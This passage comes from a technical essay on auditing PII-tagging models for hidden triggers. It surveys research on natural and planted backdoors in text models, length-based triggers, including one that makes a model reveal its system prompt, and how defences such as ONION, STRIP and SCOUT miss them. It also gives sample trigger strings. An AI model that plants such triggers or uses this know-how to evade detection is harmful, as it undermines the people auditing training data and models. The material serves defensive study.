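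The wording of the inserted sentences is one possible shortcut. If "I can be reached at" always comes before PII in the training data, a tagger can learn to mark whatever follows it, including text that isn't PII, such as "the front desk".

A tagger can also memorise the generated values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator combines 1,000 first names with 1,000 surnames to make 50,000 training examples. It can produce a million full names, so a test set from the same generator could consist entirely of full names absent from the training data, even though each first name and surname appeared there about 50 times. A tagger that had merely memorised those 2,000 words would pass the test but miss names from outside the lists. Missing unfamiliar names is an ordinary weakness. A trigger would be an irrelevant feature of the text, such as a language model's polished prose, that determined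 whether the tagger marked names at all.

Savkin and colleagues trained a tagger on their legal questions and tested it on their medical consultations, then did the reverse. F1 ranged from 87.8% to 98.5% across the types of PII. The topics of the two sets differ, but the same language model wrote both and the same library filled them in, so the scores don't measure how much the tagger depends on quirks of that process. However, a tagger can't succeed by marking everything that looks like PII, because some of those details are unlabelled. Presidio, which doesn't distinguish the author's e-mail address from anyone else's, had a recall of 91.8% but a precision of only 33.7% for e-mail addresses in the legal questions.

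Missing labels do more harm when they all come from one source, as in the footer example. If 1% of the names in a training set lack labels at random, a name on any page still has a 99% chance of being labeled, so the tagger makes the fewest errors by marking it. If the same number of missing labels were all on one website, the tagger could learn a trigger from them. De Bourcy and colleagues found about 10,000 missing labels in about 8,000 examples from PII-Masking-300k. They did not report whether those examples shared a format or subject.

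Combining datasets can have a similar effect even if every label is correct by its own dataset's rules. When de Bourcy and colleagues fine-tuned Privacy Filter on 10% of *SPY*'s training examples, the improvement was mostly in precision, which rose from 0.414 to 0.963, presumably in large part because the tagger learned to leave other people's details alone. If a developer merges *SPY* with datasets that label everyone's details, the tagger has to learn two rules, and the only clues to which one applies are the subject and style of the text. The tagger could then leave a sick relative's name unmasked in a real patient's message because the message reads like a *SPY* consultation.

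Rare tokens are another possible source. A base model learns little about a string it has rarely seen. If that string then appears in a few dozen labelled passages that happen to contain no PII, those passages may largely determine how the tagger responds to it. Attackers exploit the same property. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) list planted triggers such as "cf", "mn" and "bb", as well as invisible zero-width characters, in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. Ordinary web pages also contain odd strings and invisible characters, but their effect on PII taggers is unknown.

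### Privacy Filter's stress tests

De Bourcy and colleagues also used synthetic texts to test how Privacy Filter handles missing context and unusual formatting. They did not train on data generated in the same way.

They first varied the position of a cue, such as "my home landline number", in three sets of about 1,200 short English examples. Recall for phone numbers was 0.919 with the cue before the number, 0.574 with the cue after it and 0.318 with no cue. Recall for dates followed the same pattern, at 0.894, 0.496 and 0.220. Recall for e-mail addresses, which are recognisable by their form, stayed above 0.96 in all three sets.

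Low recall without a cue is an ordinary weakness, because the cue is relevant evidence. Without it, a string of digits could just as well be an order number.

A reader gets the same evidence whether the cue comes before or after the phone number. If the two sets contain the same phone numbers, the tagger found at least 34.5% of them (0.919 − 0.574) only when the cue came first. The trigger effect rate would then be at least 0.345 ÷ 0.919, or about 0.38, and putting the cue second would count as an unintended trigger. Privacy Filter's base model read text only from left to right, which might explain the pattern. Alternatively, the tagger's training examples might mostly have put the cue first. De Bourcy and colleagues did not test either explanation.

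The absolute figures need some caution because the model card lists two values for overall recall, 0.863 in one table and 0.956 in another, for what seem to be the same 1,181 English examples with the cue in front. It doesn't explain the difference.

A second group of tests changed the PII itself or described it misleadingly:

| Change | Examples | Precision | Recall | Under the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
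| Unusual spacing | 270 | 0.699 | 0.631 | Possible trigger |
| Line breaks within the PII | 219 | 0.453 | 0.812 | Possible trigger |
| Look-alike symbols | 247 | 0.824 | 0.907 | Possible trigger |
| Digits written as words | 156 | 0.715 | 0.674 | Possible trigger |
| "[dot]" and similar in addresses | 85 | 0.561 | 0.976 | Possible trigger |
| Phonetic alphabet | 115 | 0.273 | 0.694 | Unclear |
| Misleading description | 178 | 0.728 | 0.687 | Ordinary weakness |

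A line break doesn't change whether a web address is private, so it shouldn't change the tagger's output. In one example, a link to someone's profile ran over several lines, and the tagger marked two fragments of it as people's names. Line breaks would therefore be an over-masking trigger, while unusual spacing would mainly cause misses. The tagger may do badly on these formats because its training data contained few of them. They would still be triggers, because the definition depends on whether a feature should matter, not why the tagger responds to it.

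The phonetic alphabet is less clear, because "Charlie" and "Oscar" are also names. The misleading descriptions, such as the supposed dice rolls, give the tagger relevant but false evidence, so the mistakes they cause are an ordinary weakness.

The table can only list possible triggers, because de Bourcy and colleagues did not run the same texts with normal formatting. The low recall of 0.631 with unusual spacing may be partly due to the kinds of PII in the set. Addresses, for example, had a recall of only 0.414 in the earlier test, even with a normal format and a cue in front.

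In another test, a writer announces "marigold" as an alias for an account number and gives the number much later. The tagger's recall fell as the distance between the announcement and the number grew. This is also an ordinary weakness, since the tagger increasingly fails to use evidence it needs. None of the tests added an irrelevant line elsewhere on the page, so they could not have revealed a trigger like the forum footer.

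### Wikipedia style in quality filters

The quality filters that select web pages for training sets provide better evidence that a text classifier can learn an unintended dependence on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested three classifiers that score a page's educational value, usually from 0 to 5. They randomly sampled 100,000 documents from FineWeb, a large web corpus, and had a language model rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. They told the model to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions.

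| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Share crossing the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers documents that scored 2 or less as originally written but passed after the rewrite. For FineWeb-Edu, the figure is 6% in the body of the paper and about 7% in the abstract. With a stricter threshold of 4, about 1% of the rewritten documents still wrongly passed FineWeb-Edu.

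The effect varied widely between documents. A customer's note about chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, while a worksheet on binary code that already scored 4.17 ended at 4.15. In another test of FineWeb-Edu, with 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas, the average score rose in every area.

Not all of this increase is an error. The scoring instructions behind FineWeb-Edu reward coherent text and a clear, consistent style, so turning a jumbled page into an orderly article may deserve an extra point. But it's hard to see why a note about tea should gain more than two. Wikipedia style therefore probably acts as a trigger for some documents, though others among the 6% or 7% may have improved.

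All three classifiers start from the same base model, Snowflake-Arctic-Embed-M, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. A preference for encyclopaedic prose could come from the base model, the labels or both. Testing filters built on other base models would help separate these causes.

The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from scores that a large language model had assigned. To check those labels, the researchers gave the same scoring instructions to three master's students, who each scored the same 100 documents. On average, the students' scores were 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The labels are therefore partly at fault, because a classifier trained on scores that are too high will learn to score too high.

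However, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose documents for which the classifier's two scores differed most, so the gap of 0.77 is not an estimate for typical web pages. The gap also measures how high the annotator's scores are in general, not whether the annotator scores Wikipedia style higher. Comparing the annotator's own scores for the two versions of each document would test that directly. A PII tagger trained on a language model's labels could inherit that model's biases in the same way.

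### Natural backdoors in normally trained models

A Wikipedia-style rewrite changes a whole document, but adding a few words can also trigger errors. Wallace and colleagues found such words with a program that starts from a string like "the the the" and repeatedly swaps in words that increase the model's errors. When they put "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews, a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though no one had planted a backdoor in it.

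Word counts in the training data don't explain all of these triggers. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that answer questions by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. Triggers made of high-PMI words did only slightly better than inserting the wrong answer. The models seemed to rely on the type of phrase, such as a person's name for a "who" question. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, their original triggers succeeded at least 96% of the time. An auditor who looked only for suspicious word counts would miss shortcuts like this.

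A person would probably notice nonsense like "zoning tapping fiennes", but *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that read as natural text.

Tao and colleagues call triggers in normally trained models "natural backdoors". They downloaded 56 such models (40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and 2 models that analyse program code) and found at least one natural backdoor in each. For every text classifier, adding ten or fewer words changed the output on more than 80% of the test texts. Adding the single word "tomatoes" reversed about 90% of one sentiment classifier's outputs.

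The researchers found 315 natural backdoors, but some would not count as triggers under the definition used for taggers. For example, one method replaced half of an image with half of another, so a change in the classifier's answer is hardly a mistake.

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They built triggers using three image classifiers, then tried them on classifiers with other designs trained on the same data. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time. Retraining a classifier with different settings sometimes weakened the triggers, but they usually still worked about half the time or more. They tested only image classifiers, although the SNLI results suggest that the data matter for text too.

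Natural backdoors are numerous, but an ordinary corpus may set off few of them. Researchers found these triggers by searching for them, and a string that nobody writes does no harm until an attacker uses it. A trigger in a footer or layout that thousands of pages share is a more immediate concern. The text classifiers in these studies gave each text a single label, so the results may not carry over to a tagger.

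### Telling a planted trigger from an accident

If normal training can produce triggers, an auditor who finds one may want to know whether someone planted it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that the auditor cannot tell without assumptions about the data or the attack.

They illustrate the argument with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in the training set, and the resulting classifier tended to label other pictures "cat" when they added a hat. The altered training pictures still showed cats, so their labels were correct, and a real collection could happen to contain many cats in hats. They also found a trigger that needed no tampering with the data, since adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball".

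These examples don't prove a general theorem, but the central point needs little proof. Suppose that an attacker and a careless annotator would leave behind exactly the same dataset. Any test that uses only the dataset must then give the same result in both cases. In terms of probability:

odds of an attack after seeing the data = odds before × p(data | attack) ÷ p(data | accident)

If both explanations, attack and accident, predict the data equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. To get any other ratio, the auditor has to assume something about what attacks or accidents usually look like.

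Such assumptions can be reasonable. One skipped batch would easily explain missing labels beside an odd string on a single website, but it is a poor explanation if the same string appears beside missing labels on forty unrelated sites.

Tao and colleagues provide evidence that typical planted triggers behave differently from natural ones. They tested STRIP, a defence that blends a suspect image with many clean ones and checks whether the classifier's output stays the same. STRIP is effective against planted triggers, which tend to dominate the blended image. Natural triggers resemble features that the classifier normally uses, so they don't stand out from the features of the clean images. At its best, STRIP missed fewer than 20% of naturally triggered images for only 3 of 20 models.

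This difference depends on the attacker using a conspicuous trigger, and a pasted hat might not be conspicuous enough. Some tools also confuse planted triggers with natural ones. One scanner designed to find planted triggers detected 65 of the natural ones. According to Tao and colleagues, *EX-RAY* (2021) presents a method for distinguishing the two and found that natural backdoors cause scanners to report many clean models as backdoored.

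An attacker who controls the training can make the auditor's task even harder. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that only someone with a secret key can use, whereas anyone can potentially exploit a natural weakness. An auditor without the key can't use this difference to tell whether a backdoor was planted, because the backdoored model looks exactly like a clean one.

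Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, which is that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define strength as the effect of adding one more training example with the feature:

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The output measures how strongly the model favours the example's label. To estimate strength, the researchers trained 100,000 image classifiers for each of eight attacks, in most cases on random halves of the training data. For seven of the attacks, a randomly chosen poisoned example had at least a 97% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen clean one.

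In the remaining attack, which poisoned 5% of the data, the figure was only 61%. Half of the training data still contained so many poisoned examples that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the figure to 99%. The researchers could recognise the failure because they knew which examples they had poisoned, but an auditor would not know.

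The method measures a feature's effect, not the intent behind it. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this. They reason that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger.

Their argument is less discouraging for PII than for photographs of cats in hats, because the labels in the footer example are wrong. A second annotator can see that names are unlabelled without knowing who caused the problem. Relabelling would not help if the pages with the footer really contained no PII, because their labels would already be correct. The tagger might still learn to mark nothing whenever the footer appears.

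An auditor can repair either fault without knowing whether it was deliberate. Intent matters more when the auditor is deciding whether to trust other data from the same supplier, and records of who supplied and labelled each batch are better evidence of intent than the text.

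## Testing the tagger with altered inputs

An auditor who can run a tagger can look for triggers without access to its weights or its training data. The obvious method is to read a random sample of tagged passages, but it works poorly on rare triggers. The forum footer appears in 0.05% of passages, so the chance that n random passages include it at least once is

1 − 0.9995ⁿ

This reaches 95% at about 6,000 passages, which is 100 hours of reading at a minute each.

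Seeing the footer once wouldn't reveal much. If each passage contains two PII spans, then in 6,000 passages the tagger would miss about 240 spans for ordinary reasons and about five because of the footer, and those five wouldn't look unusual. The auditor would have to read about 31,400 passages for a 95% chance of seeing at least ten with the footer.

### Paired tests

Altering the input on purpose is much more efficient. The auditor takes a carrier text (an ordinary passage with known PII), runs the tagger on it, adds a candidate trigger and runs the tagger again. A tagger with fixed weights gives practically the same output each time it reads the same text, so any difference comes from the alteration.

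In the running example, the auditor uses 200 passages with one PII span each. The tagger finds 196 spans without the footer and 20 with it. If those 20 are among the 196, the footer made the tagger miss 176 spans, and the trigger effect rate is 176 ÷ 196, or about 0.90. These 400 runs measure an effect that might not appear in thousands of random passages. The spans should come from 200 different passages, because ten names in one passage may all change together.

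Adding any line might slightly change the tagger's output, so the auditor needs a third version of each passage with a neutral line of the same length, such as a sentence about library opening hours. If the neutral line makes the tagger miss 4 spans and the footer makes it miss 176, the footer's wording or format must account for most of the difference.

For weaker candidates, it helps to count changes in both directions. Suppose a line makes the tagger miss 12 spans it had found and find 3 it had missed. If the line had no systematic effect, each of these 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 12 or more losses would be 576 ÷ 32,768, or about 1.8%. That is decent evidence about a line the auditor already suspected, but very weak evidence if the line was one of 100,000 candidates, since about 1,800 harmless lines could produce a result at least this lopsided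 by chance.

The tagger's scores can show an effect before any label changes. In the "Ben Morgan" example, the correct sequence scored 12.0 and the all-background sequence scored 8.0. A line that lowered the B score for "Ben" by 1.5 and raised the O score by 1.5 would change these totals to 10.5 and 9.5. The tagger would still find the name, but its margin would shrink from 4.0 to 1.0. A shift of that size is easy to detect when averaged over many carriers, and a slightly stronger version of the same line might hide the name.

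To test a format or style, the auditor has to rewrite the text around the PII, because neither can be inserted as a string. The PII should stay the same unless its format is the feature under test. For example, a language model can turn a forum post into an encyclopaedia entry, and a program can then check that every name and number is unchanged.

The auditor also needs carriers without PII. A candidate that makes the tagger mark product codes or place names in these carriers is an over-masking trigger.

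### Where to put the candidate

A candidate trigger can have no effect because it is too far from the PII. Privacy Filter accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, but information can travel at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens through its layers. A footer at the bottom of a 5,000-token page can therefore affect names only in roughly the last fifth of the page.

The limit of 1,024 tokens is a theoretical maximum. Information from that far away has to move the full distance in each of the eight layers, and it may weaken along the way. An auditor should start with the candidate a few dozen tokens from the PII, then repeat the test at several distances, such as 100, 300 and 900 tokens. A placement beyond 1,024 tokens is a useful control. If the labels change there too, the cause is probably the software around the model, such as a step that splits the page into pieces.

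The candidate trigger should also keep its natural form and position. A footer normally stands on its own line after the text, and the tagger may have learned the line break as part of the trigger. Putting the footer between "my home landline number" and the digits would separate the number from its cue. OpenAI's stress tests showed that Privacy Filter's recall depends heavily on such cues, so a miss there could be an ordinary weakness rather than a sign of a backdoor.

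### Scanning the vocabulary

An auditor who has no suspected trigger can try every token in the tagger's vocabulary. Earlier work on text classifiers did this with words. *WeDef* (2022), a paper on defending such classifiers, describes a method that inserts each word into 100 harmless texts and treats it as a trigger if more than 90% of the classifier's answers become wrong. The share of answers that become wrong is called the label flip rate, a measure from *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020).

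A threshold of 90% is too strict for a tagger audit. A string as strong as the footer, which changes about 90% of spans, would fail to exceed it about half the time. The threshold should depend on how many spans harmless tokens change.

If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and the auditor inserts each one into 50 short carrier texts with one PII span each, the tagger has to process 10 million inputs. At about 240 characters per input, that is about 2.4 gigabytes of text. The tagger in *StarCoder* processed about a gigabyte per GPU-hour, so at that speed the scan would take two or three GPU-hours.

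Suppose also that a harmless token changes 2% of spans, and that these changes are independent of one another. The auditor flags any token that changes at least 10 of its 50 spans. For a harmless token, the probability is

P(10 or more changes) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 50

which is about 5 in 100 million. Over 200,000 tokens, the expected number of false alarms is about 0.01. The threshold is still low enough to catch fairly weak triggers. A token that changes 30% of spans has a 96% chance of reaching it, though one that changes 10% has a chance of only about 2.5%.

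The assumption of independence is doubtful, because carriers often resemble one another. Suppose the 50 carriers came from ten templates, five from each, and that a token which changes one carrier changes all five from the same template. A harmless token still changes 2% of carriers on average, but it now needs to affect only two templates to reach ten changes. The probability of that is about 1.6%, or about 3,200 false alarms over the whole scan.

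Some tokens also change the labels of many spans for good reasons. Inserting "Ltd" after a surname can turn a person's name into a company's, and "sample" before a number suggests that the number isn't real. The auditor should test every flagged token again on new, varied carriers and read the results before calling it a trigger. Retesting 3,200 tokens on 200 carriers takes only 640,000 runs.

The larger problem is that a scan of single tokens can miss the footer altogether. Most of the footer's tokens are common words that also appear in thousands of correctly labelled passages. The tagger learns from those passages that each word is harmless by itself, so it may react only to the combination. The scan would still succeed if one unusual token, such as part of the mirror site's name, had a strong effect alone.

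Testing every combination of tokens is impractical, even for pairs. Placing each of the 40 billion ordered pairs in 50 carriers would produce 2 trillion inputs, which would take one GPU about 55 years at the same speed as before. A trigger such as a footer may have ten tokens or more. A gradient-guided search can avoid trying every combination, but it requires the tagger's weights.

A corpus builder can use less compute by taking candidates from the text that the tagger will clean. A program can count the lines that recur across pages and insert each of the 100,000 most common ones into 50 carriers, or 5 million inputs in total. In a corpus of a billion passages, the footer would appear about 500,000 times, so the program would probably include it. This method won't find a planted trigger that an attacker has not yet used on any page.

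People who have the training data can also search it for possible trigger words. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) ranks words by a score based on their frequency, then tests the candidates on the model. The true trigger caused far more errors than the other candidates. But the ranking works less well for rare triggers. When 0.2% of the data was poisoned (about seven examples), the trigger's score was close to the average. It began to stand out only as the share rose towards 1%.

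### Comparing the tagger with other detectors

Another way to find candidates is to run other detectors on the same real pages and check where they disagree with the tagger. This needs no labeling, so it can cover millions of passages instead of the few thousand a person can read.

Suppose a million passages each contain one phone number, and 500 of the passages have the footer. The tagger misses 90% of the numbers in passages with the footer and 2% of the rest. A set of regular expressions finds 85% of the numbers, and its errors are independent of the tagger's.

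| | Pages with the footer | Other pages |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 500 | 999,500 |
| Numbers the tagger misses | 450 | 19,990 |
| Of these, numbers the patterns find | about 380 | about 17,000 |
| Share of passages with a disagreement | 76.5% | 1.7% |

Most of the disagreements are still unrelated to the footer, which appears in only about 2.2% of the passages with a disagreement. But it appears in just 0.05% of all passages, so it is about 44 times as common in passages with a disagreement as in the whole set. Ranking every recurring line by this ratio should put the footer near the top.

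Many lines will rank highly without being triggers. Privacy Filter is supposed to mark phone numbers only if they belong to private people, while a pattern marks any string of the right shape. The line "Contact our sales office" would therefore appear in many disagreements in which the tagger was right. The auditor can use a paired test to distinguish such lines from triggers. If the auditor adds the sales line to the end of a passage with someone's home number, well away from the number, the tagger should still mark the number. The tagger stops marking it when the forum footer is added in the same place.

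Patterns can't help if a trigger hides only names, so the auditor then needs a second learned tagger, ideally one with a different base model, training data and source of labels. *StarCoder 2* reused the source code tagger from *StarCoder* unchanged, so its copy would be useless as a check on the original because both would miss the same names.

Once a page looks suspicious, the auditor can look for the cause by deleting parts of the page. *WeDef* calls this remove-and-compare, and does it by deleting a suspicious word and checking whether the model's prediction changes. On a page of 64 lines, it's faster to start by deleting half of the lines, keeping the one with the missed name, and checking whether the tagger now finds the name. If it does, the deleted half contained the cause; otherwise the cause is still on the page. When a single line is responsible, repeating this on the half that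 contains the cause finds the line in about six rounds.

Halving can fail if the trigger needs two lines together, or if either of two lines is enough. Deletion is still better than the vocabulary scan at finding combinations. If a trigger needs ten tokens together, deleting any one of them disables it, while inserting one into a clean carrier does nothing. But if either of two strings can hide the name, deleting one has no effect, while inserting one into a clean carrier hides the name. An auditor should therefore use both methods.

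### ONION and STRIP

Several tools can screen texts automatically, without a suspected trigger to test. *RAP* (2021) describes two of them, ONION and STRIP, as online defences, meaning that they check each input while the model is in use. Both were designed for models that give a whole text one label.

ONION looks for words that don't fit their surroundings. As Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, explain, a language model first computes the perplexity of the full sentence, p₀, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text. It then computes the perplexity again with each word left out in turn. The suspicion score of word i is

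fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A high score means the sentence reads much more naturally without that word. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION against five attacks on three datasets. On average, it lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one point. In one experiment, the attack always succeeded when ONION left the trigger word in place, and succeeded 18% of the time when ONION removed it.

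The footer would be harder to remove. One of the five attacks used a whole sentence as its trigger, and in seven of nine comparisons ONION worked less well against it than against rare single words. With one BERT model and a dataset of film reviews, ONION cut the success rate of rare-word triggers from 100% to 38%, but that of the sentence trigger only to about 76%. Deleting one word from a fluent sentence seldom makes the text more natural, so ONION leaves most of the sentence in place. ONION has even less to delete when the trigger is a style. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that an attack using emotional style still succeeded at least 98% of the time on news articles after ONION had processed them.

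ONION also has a particular drawback for PII tagging, because the normal words it deletes by mistake are mostly rare, as surnames, usernames and account numbers often are. If ONION deletes a surname from the tagger's copy of a page, the tagger can't mark it, and the surname may stay in the page that goes into the corpus.

STRIP, described earlier for images, has a version for text. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, make 100 copies of each text and replace 70% of the words in each copy with prominent words from other texts. The classifier should become unsure about a clean text after such heavy changes. If a strong trigger is present, it should stay confident. They measure this with entropy, averaged over the N copies:

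H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class i for copy n. With two classes, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 1, and a 99–1 split has an entropy of about 0.08. STRIP flags texts whose average entropy is unusually low.

With the threshold set to flag 3% of clean texts, STRIP missed 2.05% of triggered film reviews and 3.5% of triggered consumer complaints. With it set to flag 0.5% of clean texts, STRIP missed 19.9% of the reviews and 36.9% of the complaints. These results are for LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with triggers of seven to ten separate words.

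Running this test on a training corpus would produce many false alarms and take a lot of compute. *Olmo 3* had 9.7 billion web documents left after deduplication, so a 3% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 290 million of them. Tagging 100 copies of every file would increase the 800 GPU-hours *StarCoder* used for tagging to about 80,000.

Random replacement may also destroy the trigger. If the tagger needs all six words of a footer, the trigger will still work in only about 0.07% of copies (0.3⁶). Gao and colleagues' longer triggers must have worked at least partly when some of their words were missing.

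Low entropy is weaker evidence of a trigger in a tagger than in a classifier. A trigger that hides a name makes the tagger label it as background with high confidence, but the tagger also labels words like "the" and "bicycle" that way in any context. STRIP would need the name's location to treat this confidence as suspicious. The auditor has that location when the carrier contains known PII, but a paired test is simpler there.

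### SCOUT

Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, look at how much each word influences the model instead of how odd it looks. Their tool cleans a training set before the final model learns from it, so it requires the training data. It works as follows:

- It trains a small temporary model, the probe, on a sample with equal numbers of examples from each class.
- For every training example in the class that an attacker might want the model to choose, it deletes one word at a time and records how far the probe's score for that class falls.
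- It averages these falls for each word over all the examples that contain it, and flags the words with the highest averages.
- It removes the examples in that class that contain a flagged word, discards the probe and trains the final model on the rest.

The influence of word t in text x on class c is

S(t, x, c) = f(x)[c] − f(x without t)[c]

where f(x)[c] is the probe's score for that class. A natural-looking word can have a high average, which is the advantage over ONION. Depending on the model and dataset, the procedure added 19% to 32% to training time.

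Afane and colleagues compared SCOUT with other defences on four older attacks and three new ones. The new attacks use triggers that fit the subject of the text. One uses the word "fever" to push a medical classifier towards diagnoses related to high blood pressure. Another uses the name of an invented social media app to make a classifier overlook social media addiction. The table gives attack success rates for DistilBERT, one of their models. The first four attacks are on film reviews.

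| Trigger | No defence | ONION | STRIP | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 96.2% | 29.5% | 27.3% | 14.8% |
| Fixed sentence | 97.8% | 42.1% | 30.1% | 26.8% |
| Sentence structure | 98.9% | 71.6% | 63.9% | 56.3% |
| Biblical style | 98.4% | 70.5% | 67.2% | 41.6% |
| App name | 100.0% | 67.2% | 92.7% | 44.2% |
| "Fever" | 94.2% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 31.4% |

SCOUT has the lowest success rate in every row, but a trigger that works 30% or 40% of the time can still do a lot of harm. The paper's claim that SCOUT consistently outperforms the alternatives is too strong. With MobileBERT, another small model, SCOUT was the worst of the five defences against rare words in long film reviews, with a success rate of 23.6% compared with 15.5% for the best defence.

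The tests also differ from the footer example. Poisoned examples made up 5% to 10% of the training data, compared with 0.08% for the footer, and a probe trained on a small sample might see too few footers to learn the trigger. Afane and colleagues note that they tested mainly text classification, as most research on these defences does. SCOUT also flags a fixed percentage of words, so it always flags some, even in clean data.

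A version for taggers would have to measure how deleting each word changes the background score of a nearby name. The names on the footer pages have no labels, so this would require a reliable list of names, which a second tagger could supply. Deleting one word from the footer might then make the tagger detect the name again, and averaging over 400 passages would reveal even a modest effect.

### Triggers made of length

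All of these tools look for something in the text, but a trigger can depend only on the length of the input. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, planted such triggers in generative language models. The poisoned examples contained ordinary text, with no suspicious words or padding. Some models learned to misbehave above a certain number of tokens, others within a range of lengths or at one exact length.

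The attack is possible because a language model gets the order of its tokens from positional encoding, which it can also learn to use as a signal of length. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this by giving texts of 30 to 60 tokens to a model whose trigger was a length of at least 90 tokens. When they doubled the spacing between the position numbers, without adding any words, the share of texts receiving the attacker's answer rose from 24.2% to 81.7%. Tripling the spacing raised the share to 100%. Moving all the positions by the same amount had no effect.

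Most of the experiments used text classification, with the model writing the label. The usual training set for news topics had 3,000 clean and 300 poisoned examples. The main results were:

- Ninety poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 91.43%, and the rate approached 100% when poison made up about 5% of the data. An untampered model already gives the attacker's chosen answer about 25% of the time, because there are four topics.
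- With the usual amount of poison, all three kinds of length trigger succeeded more than 96% of the time. In one model, accuracy on other texts fell only from 91.68% to 91.01%.
- Adding 100 correctly labelled examples that met the length condition reduced success to 94.90% for a minimum length and to 78.12% for an exact length.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues used a programming dataset to train a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the company that runs it, when the trigger appeared. They then fine-tuned the model on clean news articles. The trigger still worked about 40% of the time, although the model's accuracy on the news task was almost normal, at 91.55%. Fine-tuning a downloaded tagger on clean data may therefore not remove a length trigger, though this result comes from one pair of tasks.

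ONION had little effect on these triggers. At its most aggressive setting, attack success fell from 100% to 90.5%, because deleting words had shortened some texts to below the threshold. STRIP worked only by accident, because the version Wen and colleagues used adds about 60 tokens to each copy. This pushed texts of 65 to 70 tokens well over the threshold of 90 and made the backdoored model unusually confident. For texts of 25 to 34 tokens, the backdoored model's entropy was about the same as a clean model's.

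They did not test SCOUT, but it would probably fail because deleting any word shortens the text by about the same amount, so no word would stand out. A vocabulary scan has the same weakness, because adding one token to a 40-token carrier leaves it far below a 90-token threshold. If the carriers were 89 tokens long, almost every candidate would look like a trigger. A paired test guards against that mistake by including a neutral line of equal length.

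Length triggers are fairly easy to find once an auditor looks for them. Wen and colleagues recommend testing texts with similar meanings at controlled lengths and watching for abrupt changes in behaviour. For a tagger, the auditor can keep a name and its immediate surroundings fixed and add neutral sentences further away. Testing fifty carriers at every length from 1 to 2,000 tokens would take at most 100,000 runs, a hundredth of the number needed for the vocabulary scan. Testing fewer lengths would often be enough, because the triggers also partly worked at lengths close to their targets. Recall may drift slowly for ordinary reasons as texts get longer, but a sudden fall at, say, 600 tokens would need an explanation.

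A trigger can also combine a string with a minimum text length. Wen and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only if a text began with "cf" and exceeded a certain length. At first the model also reacted to "cf" in shorter texts, but after training on more examples near the threshold, it reacted only when both conditions were met. An auditor who scans only short carrier texts would miss such a trigger. Repeating the vocabulary scan at five lengths would catch many of these triggers, but it would require 50 million inputs, most of them longer than those in the original scan.

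It's uncertain how well a length trigger would work in Privacy Filter. The tagger uses rotary positional encoding, as many generative models do, but its scores for a token can't depend on anything more than 1,024 tokens away, including where the text begins or ends. A name in the middle of a 3,000-token page would get the same scores in the middle of a 30,000-token page if the surrounding text were the same. The auditor therefore doesn't need to test texts longer than about 2,050 tokens, provided that the tests also vary how far the name is from the beginning and the end.

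## Searching the model's weights for a trigger

A vocabulary scan can try every token but not every combination of tokens, so it can miss a footer that triggers the backdoor only as a whole. An auditor who has the tagger's weights can calculate gradients, which show how the tagger's scores would change if the numbers representing an input token changed slightly. Trigger inversion uses these gradients to build, step by step, a string that makes the tagger misbehave. The auditor needs to decide what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

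### The objective for a tagger

The auditor inserts one string, t, into many carrier texts with known PII. The search then looks for the string that pushes the PII tokens furthest towards the background label, on average:

J(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ [scoreᵢ − scoreᵢ(correct label)]

The sum covers all N PII tokens in the carriers. In the "Ben Morgan" example, "Ben" normally scored 1.0 as background and 4.0 as the beginning of a name, a difference of −3.0. After the shift, the scores were 3.5 and 1.5, a difference of +2.0.

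The auditor should average over many carriers because adding the right nonsense to a text can make almost any tagger miss some name in some text. The auditor should also keep some carriers out of the search and test the final string on them, in case it only works on the texts used to find it.

The decoder can drop a whole name when only the first token changes, so a search objective that counts all tokens equally may score a string too low if it affects only first tokens. The auditor can avoid this by scoring only the first token of each span, or by comparing the total for the all-background sequence with the total for the correct one. In either case, the final test is the trigger effect rate on decoded spans.

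A trigger may hide names but not phone numbers, so it's better to run a separate search for each category of PII. To look for over-masking, the auditor searches instead for a string that raises the PII scores of harmless tokens.

### One step of the search

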